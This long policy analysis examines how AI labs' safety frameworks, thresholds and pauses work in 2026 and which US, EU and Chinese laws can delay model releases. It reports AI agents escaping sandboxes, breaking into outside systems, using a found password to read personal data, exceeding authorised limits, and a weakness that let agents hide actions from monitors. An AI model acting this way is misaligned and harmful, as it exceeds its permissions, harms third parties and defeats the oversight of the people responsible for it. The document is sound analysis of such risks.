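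Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to its stock market prospectus. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. Both judgements can be right because the later one concerns the pace of the whole company rather than a single model.

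Zinner makes a good argument for relying on forecasts here. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a developer that waits for proof will decide too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check data, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

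Crossing this threshold can trigger the outside review of a Risk Report, but it does not stop a release. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. At the end of November it added a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

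Anthropic has also rewritten its thresholds several times. In 2024 it turned the one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a checkpoint that leads only to more tests and preparation, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not need stronger safeguards. It revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. The July change made clear that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress constant. Anthropic publishes a reason for each change, and a threshold written two years ago may well measure the wrong thing. But the company both writes and interprets the thresholds, and it profits from the releases, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a change fixes a mistake or relaxes a requirement for the company's benefit.

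### Safety cases and risk reports

Tests alone settle little, so developers also have to argue from the results, and a safety case is one way to do so. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for frontier AI developers. The writer of a safety case starts with one large claim, divides it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, which lets a critic point to the weakest part.

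Anthropic's August Risk Report treats misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, in much the same way. One of its eight main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained these models, and direct assessment of their behaviour. Two of the four support only a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

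Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model one time in four. If the checks are independent, all four miss it one time in 256. If the model can fool all of them with the same trick, they all miss it one time in four. A safety case shows the reader where the independence has to come from, but writing one doesn't make the checks independent.

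The writer of a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, but in a Risk Report Anthropic may concede that a model poses significant risks and then argue that the benefits justify them. Anthropic must also say which thresholds it thinks it has crossed, whether it meets the recommended standard for each, and how its safeguards have changed since the last report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing. thezvi supports this but asks who would decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough. He doubts anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements, covering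 models in external use and, in some cases, internal use.

In September 2026 OpenAI said developers should have to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. They would then have to make the case during training, when a model may first act on real computers. Because the model would be unfinished, the developer would have to rely on forecasts of its abilities, tests of partly trained versions and evidence that the training environment can contain it. OpenAI's own framework already goes some way toward this for models at the Critical level, and in August the company said it was strengthening safeguards at all stages of training because Astra might reach that level. The requirement would matter most if someone other than the developer could reject the case.

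### When the standard depends on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 and dropped both its pledge to pause and a fairly firm condition for release. Under the version in force in May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed no more.

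Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

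Anthropic judged that its earlier policy had partly worked. thezvi summarises the successes as somewhat stronger safeguards, similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and state laws that built on the idea. But developers and governments never agreed on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments acted slowly.

Critics mostly accept that the competitive problem is real. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break its word. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later agreements harder, among labs and between labs and governments. This seems right to me as a matter of bargaining, because a promise to pause is most valuable to a rival or a regulator when pausing would hurt the company most, which is also when the company has the most reason to withdraw it. Holden Karnofsky, who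 advocated the rewrite at Anthropic, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better. If so, Anthropic could have made its first promise conditional on what other developers did, and nobody would have relied on more than that.

Anthropic had published four further revisions by mid-November, the latest being version 3.4, dated 8 July. None restored the pledge, though version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

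The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

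Neither duty to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Evidence of how far along competitors are may also be hard to get. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which accounted for much of its acceleration. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its public products would have missed these models, and Anthropic presumably knows no more about its competitors.

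OpenAI's clause lets it lower its standard. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival has released its model without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the last one requires little if the rival is the least careful developer.

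### Which criteria look beyond the model

Most of the criteria concern what the model can do and how well the developer's safeguards hold. Even the thresholds that refer to the outside world use a fixed date. Anthropic's CB-2 compares a team that has the model with one that has, for example, only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Fixing the date makes sense because if the comparison moved forward each year, every model would look like a small step beyond the last one, and a developer might never cross a threshold. But it also means that the threshold doesn't change when defences improve or get worse.

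Anthropic does consider attackers when it sets standards for safeguards. For CB-2 and automated research, it recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and would base the exact requirement on the most capable attackers who might plausibly try to steal the model. When Anthropic argues that rivals impose much of the risk anyway, it must also describe those rivals' models and its own efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

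Anthropic's plan for CB-2 comes closest to a criterion of institutional readiness. The company says it will identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. That could help a health ministry a good deal. But Anthropic only has to share the recommendations, and it may release the model before anyone acts on them.

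OpenAI's decision about Astra also began with evidence about the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company explained that it could not rule out Critical ability based on internal tests and expert assessments. The threshold did not require OpenAI to find out how quickly software maintainers could repair the flaws such a model might find.

Heron could therefore pass every step, with filters that survive 3,000 attempts, secure weights and a sound safety case, while the hospitals' supplier still needed four months to install a repair. An executive weighing risks against benefits might consider that delay, and a conscientious one probably would, but neither company's framework requires it. A developer can't inspect 300 hospitals the way it can test its own model and fix its own filters, which is the best defence of this gap, but it could ask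 their supplier how long a repair takes and include the answer in the report that the executives sign.

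## When have labs held models back, and when have they gone ahead?

Because the frameworks leave so much to judgement, a developer's past decisions are a better guide to its behaviour than the wording of its policy. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A less flattering account is that labs hold back mainly after something has gone wrong, or when a rival is also waiting, so they lose little ground by delaying. thezvi, whose view falls between these, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

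If labs are willing to lose money by holding models back, the record should include expensive delays that followed no incident and that no rival matched. If labs mostly react to events, their delays should come soon after incidents or other companies' delays. Cases in which the US government stepped in, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, can't show which is true because the developer wasn't acting freely.

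### Before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 but held back the full model because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. No incident had prompted the delay, which lasted about nine months. But OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up little revenue. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, which suggests that one developer's caution can achieve little when others can repeat the work.

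Anthropic gave up much more by holding back the first Claude in the summer of 2022. The company had only about 50 employees and was not well known, and it had just trained a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he decided to keep testing its safety internally instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected it was the right decision, but that this was "not totally clear-cut".

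No incident had prompted that delay and no rival was waiting, so it is the best early evidence that a lab would hold back a model to its own disadvantage. But nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how popular chatbots would become, and Amodei probably expected Anthropic to lose much less than it did. The public also learned of the decision from the company itself, well after it was made.

Microsoft went ahead in the same year. It had set up a joint safety board with OpenAI to approve major deployments, but it tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed the test. This became public only in 2024, more than a year later, when a former OpenAI employee told the New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and then confirmed it.

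The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had only about a week to test GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A week might be enough for a model that resembles its predecessor. The early party planning is more worrying because it suggests that managers had already set the launch date and expected testing to be finished by then.

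In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time a model needed its ASL-3 protections, it would have defined the next level, ASL-4. It released Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger ASL-3, in May 2025 without fully keeping that promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these came without the detailed warning signs it had originally promised.

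The missing definition probably made little difference to the safety of Opus 4, since Anthropic did switch on the ASL-3 protections for it. It matters more as an example of how a developer can release a model on schedule and still comply with its policy by amending the policy first. Anthropic publishes its old policies and marked-up comparisons between versions, so a reporter could at least find this change without a leak.

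### OpenAI's pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held back more of its own work in 2026 than in any earlier year, beginning soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In early August, after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In the same period, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer.

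On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and began the rollout two days later. Even at this level, the framework requires sufficient safeguards but sets no minimum wait. OpenAI met its own rules by strengthening its safeguards and restricting the most advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient.

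OpenAI rolled out Astra less than four weeks after the August announcement, so the hold can have lasted no longer than that after the company raised the alarm. It may not have delayed the launch at all if OpenAI had already planned to release the model in September. A delay is hard to measure without the original schedule, which developers rarely publish.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to work on breaking out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company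 as finding no route an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

The pause had a definite cause, and OpenAI used it to find and fix real faults. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and OpenAI disclosed it so that others could fix it too. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Anyone who thought the repairs were inadequate would have been too late to object before training resumed.

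METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, could check some of this. On 22 October they reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Most holds receive less outside scrutiny than this, but the review did not establish whether the patches work, which is what matters for a restart.

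The pause also did little to slow OpenAI's sales. The company unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. That was 22 September, two days after the training pause began. The release was consistent with the pause, because the flaw concerned how OpenAI contained its most capable models during training. But customers and rivals can infer very little from a headline about a pause about what the company will release that week.

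OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, looks more like restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved the public release it had planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. But the public knows this from a newspaper, and cannot tell how badly the model did or what result would have been good enough.

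### Meta and Google

Much less is known about the other two companies. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry needed no general slowdown and that labs should police themselves without seeking permission or forming a cartel. The delay supports his case if it was long enough to fix a serious problem, but without knowing its length, the problem or the test results, readers have to take his word for it.

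Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. A restricted release keeps a model from most of the people who might misuse it, and the lab gives up less than with any other kind of hold because the model still earns some revenue and attention. The restriction does not seem to have slowed Google's other releases. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site whose count may be unreliable, lists four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November. If that is roughly right, Google was releasing models quickly just as Anthropic was preparing to announce a slowdown.

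### Anthropic's four measures

During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four of the company's models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to a third party's system and read someone's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company then suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

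In mid-September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Within a week, three sources had told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came out a few days later. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". That fairly describes what Amodei wrote, but he did not delay Anthropic's own next release.

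On 30 November he announced four separate measures, which some of the press ran together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of the company's latest model, when they apply to the training of one that doesn't exist yet. Suppose that Anthropic had just finished training Heron and was about to start on its successor:

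- The delay to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, would hold up the successor and leave Heron alone.
- The pause on general release would keep Heron from the public.
- The limit on internal deployment would keep Heron from much of Anthropic's own work.
- The 14-day wait would stop staff from using Heron to make the successor more capable, but only for two weeks.

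Anthropic postponed pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the decision. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that some of them are senior leaders. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

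Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. And if METR is right about the company's acceleration, Anthropic now makes roughly as much progress in six weeks as it did in eleven or twelve a year earlier. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the delay, though far from all of it (noted by Rojas, 2026, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

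Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the price had fallen steeply since the first day of trading, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Investors may also have read the essay as a sign that the company had very powerful models in reserve.

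Some critics doubt that the delay was a choice. One commentator quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting this as moral restraint. But in its prospectus in late October, more than a month before the essay, Anthropic had disclosed that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for over a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence than an essay that security was at least one reason for the delay. Anthropic also apparently made the decision before its shares began trading, so the delay is weaker evidence of how the company behaves under shareholder pressure than the date of the announcement suggests.

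The pause on general release concerns models that Anthropic has already built. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, after finding that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. He did not name the models or say when the pause began or would end. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, so the pause presumably began later or covers more capable models. It will last until Anthropic decides that the classifiers have improved enough.

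Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Holds on internal deployment could have prevented the worst incidents of the summer, because those happened inside the developers, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to observe. Amodei didn't say which model it was, what the tests had found or how long the limit lasted.

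The 14-day wait is the smallest of the four. It applies after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier, and is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A new model has to pass tests before staff can use it widely, so they would probably have had to wait for part of the 14 days anyway. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may extend it.

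Some outsiders could check these measures. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have embedded evaluators at Anthropic, who are independent but work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They could see whether a training run had started or whether a model was helping to build its successor. But thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Even if evaluators can see that training hasn't begun, they can't easily establish that it would otherwise have begun in November.

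### What the record supports

In each of these cases the developer decided for itself, apart from the Bing test, where the decision was Microsoft's.

| Case | What prompted it | What happened | Likely cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | Release in stages over nine months | Small | Much, since researchers could study each version |
| First Claude, 2022 | Fear of misuse and of a race | Held back; ChatGPT came out about three months later | Perhaps billions of dollars | Nothing at the time |
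| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Nothing known | Went ahead without the board's approval | None | Nothing until 2024 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | A fixed launch date | Went ahead after about a week of tests | None | Only what staff told reporters |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Concern about biological weapons | Went ahead with ASL-3 protections, ASL-4 not fully defined | None | The change in policy |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Possible Critical cyber ability | Some work paused in August, rollout from 3 September | At most four weeks | Little before the rollout |
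| OpenAI training, August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Two-week pause, with a longer hold on the largest run | Weeks of training | Little |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | A model's escape to the internet | 11-day pause | 11 days of training | Some weaknesses, but not the repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A failure to stay within authorised limits | October release shelved | A planned launch | Nothing beyond press reports |
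| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Delayed | Unknown | Nothing |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Unknown | Restricted at first | Probably small | Little |
| Anthropic's next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pre-training delayed by at least six weeks | Part of its lead | The prospectus, and what evaluators can see |
| Anthropic's general releases | Weak misuse classifiers | Paused until they improve | Some delayed launches | Only what evaluators can see |
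| Anthropic's internal deployment | Unfinished tests and controls | Limited for one model | Unknown | Only what evaluators can see |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Recursive self-improvement | Now in force as an experiment | Small | Only what evaluators can see |

Labs do sometimes hold back to their own disadvantage without an incident prompting them. The first Claude is the clearest example, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the delay to Anthropic's pre-training are reasonable examples if the companies' accounts are accurate. Holding a model after a bad test result shouldn't count as a mere reaction either, because safety frameworks are meant to make labs act on test results.

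Incidents nevertheless explain much of the labs' restraint in 2026. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after its models had got out of their test environments, and Anthropic suspended its riskier tests after its own models had done the same. Amodei's statement that no incident caused the pre-training delay may well be true in the narrow sense, but he announced the delay after a summer of break-ins, while his company was losing the support of people who had once trusted it. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Criticism can also lead a company to hold back, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is responding to criticism or an incident, or acting out of conviction.

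There is less evidence that labs wait when their rivals wait. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all held something back between August and November, but each gave its own reasons, and their models were probably reaching similar abilities at about the same time. OpenAI did openly copy the promise of embedded evaluators, but that promise does not delay any release. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that Sam Altman made the promise within hours or days of Amodei's September essay. Labs seem to respond more strongly when rivals release models, judging by Anthropic's wish to answer Astra.

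A developer also gives up less than it used to by holding back a release, because it can use the model itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, and reports that many employees no longer believe the newest models can be released safely. Some at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would look like extreme restraint from outside, even though the models would still be doing research for the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is right, and it is a reason to give more weight to limits on training and internal use than to postponed launches.

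The record is also incomplete, probably in a way that makes the labs look more cautious than they were. Some delays must have gone unreported, but companies have much more reason to announce a delay than a rushed test. The Bing test stayed hidden for more than a year, and Prothom Alo recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept quiet about a swarm of agents that had taken over a German website.

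Developers seem willing to wait a few weeks to fix a problem they have found. OpenAI's 2026 pauses with known dates lasted from 11 days to about four weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2, when far less money was at stake. It is much less clear that a developer would hold back a finished, valuable model for half a year while a rival sold one just as good. Anthropic's pause on general releases could become the first real test of that since 2022 if its classifiers still fall short when a competitor releases a better model.

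## Which laws let a government block or delay a release?

Few laws require a developer to hold back a model it wants to release. China requires something close to approval, but only for services offered to the public. The European Union can restrict or recall a model on its market. American state laws make developers publish safety criteria and follow them, but let developers choose the release date. Congress has passed no comparable law, and in 2026 the federal government instead used an executive order and export controls to influence release timing.

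| Law | Must the developer tell anyone before release? | Must anyone agree? | Can the government stop or reverse a release? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against model developers since 2 August 2026 | The Commission, once the model reaches a computing threshold | No | Yes, within the EU | A serious concern about large-scale risk, or a breach of duties |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public, at the latest on release | No | No, but the state can seek penalties | A missing report, a false statement or a broken framework |
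| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No, but the state can seek penalties | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No, but the state can seek penalties | As in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | No | No | No | None, since they regulate auditors |
| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | The internet regulator | In practice, yes | Yes | Tests against an official standard, mostly about content |
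| United Kingdom, no frontier AI statute | No | No | Only under general laws | Depends on the law |

### Holding developers to their own criteria

The other two state laws follow the pattern of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. In its analysis, the California State Assembly stresses that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers must instead explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

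Suppose Heron's framework requires outside specialists to spend two weeks trying to break a model's filters before general release, and the company releases the model after ten days. Before SB 53, the company would have broken a voluntary promise, but now California's attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and a materially false statement about compliance carries the same maximum. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which might help the attorney general learn of a violation.

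But the developer still writes the promise and can change it. It could have written "adequate testing" instead of specifying two weeks. It could also change the framework on Monday without outside approval and release Heron on Tuesday, because the law gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company has a separate compliance document for the law, so SB 53 presumably holds it to that document rather than to every safety policy it has published. A developer can therefore leave its most demanding promises out of the document that the state enforces.

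The penalty is also small compared with the value of an early release. If Heron would earn $10 million a day, skipping four days of testing gained the company $40 million, while the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The company may well worry more about damage to its reputation and the chance that a court would later use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

SB 53 gives outsiders very little notice. A developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities, limits and risk assessments before or when it deploys the model, so the hospitals' software supplier could learn about Heron when its customers do. The law doesn't count the company's own use of a model as deployment. Instead, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, so a model could be in internal use for weeks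 before it appears in one.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. The amendments removed the ban and brought the law into line with California's SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

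California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required developers to include a way to shut their models down fully. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the retreat from such rules, arguing that disclosure leaves room for experiment that approval before deployment would not. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic has often had to rewrite its own thresholds. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, likewise describe SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they work out good practice.

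Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should go further by imposing a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Agencies could also set and enforce minimum safety standards. Under such a duty, Heron's developer would not need a permit and would still choose the release date. But if its executives released the model knowing that one attack in five got past the filters, a court could find that they had broken the law even though their framework allowed the release. This duty has the difficulty Hochul raised, because nobody can tell the executives in advance whether a rate of one in five, or one in fifty, is unreasonable.

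Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the California pattern but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider this a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits start in January 2028, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

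An audit should make it harder for a developer to quietly ignore its framework, but it doesn't give the auditor a say in any particular release. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits. Illinois also requires developers to send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

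### SB 53's first year

SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' hack, which happened in the law's first year, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents can break into another company's servers without meeting either condition.

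*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judges California's SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The study reports that during the year models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which documented risks that had been hypothetical. It calls the law a critical first step but says more should follow. It concludes that California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

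The study's contributors know the subject from several sides. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The study does not credit SB 53 with delaying any release, and it interprets the law as never meant to do so. The public can't yet judge the incident reports, because the state will begin publishing anonymised summaries only in 2027.

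In California, SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-recognised independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies don't need an audit to do business in the state, but that having one can reduce their liability for harm. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits of compliance with state law. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their judgement, and anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the past year may not work on the audit.

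These rules add some of what the White House Accord left out when it asked companies to hire auditors. They would help a reader decide whether to trust an audit of Heron, but an unfavourable audit would not stop its release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and that his advisers' November recommendations include a power to order emergency shutdowns. That power is not yet law.

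### What the European Commission can do

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer may know this before training ends, so the Commission could hear of Heron months before the hospitals do. But the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

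Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Its signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, go ahead only when a model meets them, and give the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model reaches the market, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code. The rules described so far are fairly close to SB 53, except that the AI Office receives more information.

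The European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Article 93 of the EU AI Act then lets it ask the developer to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

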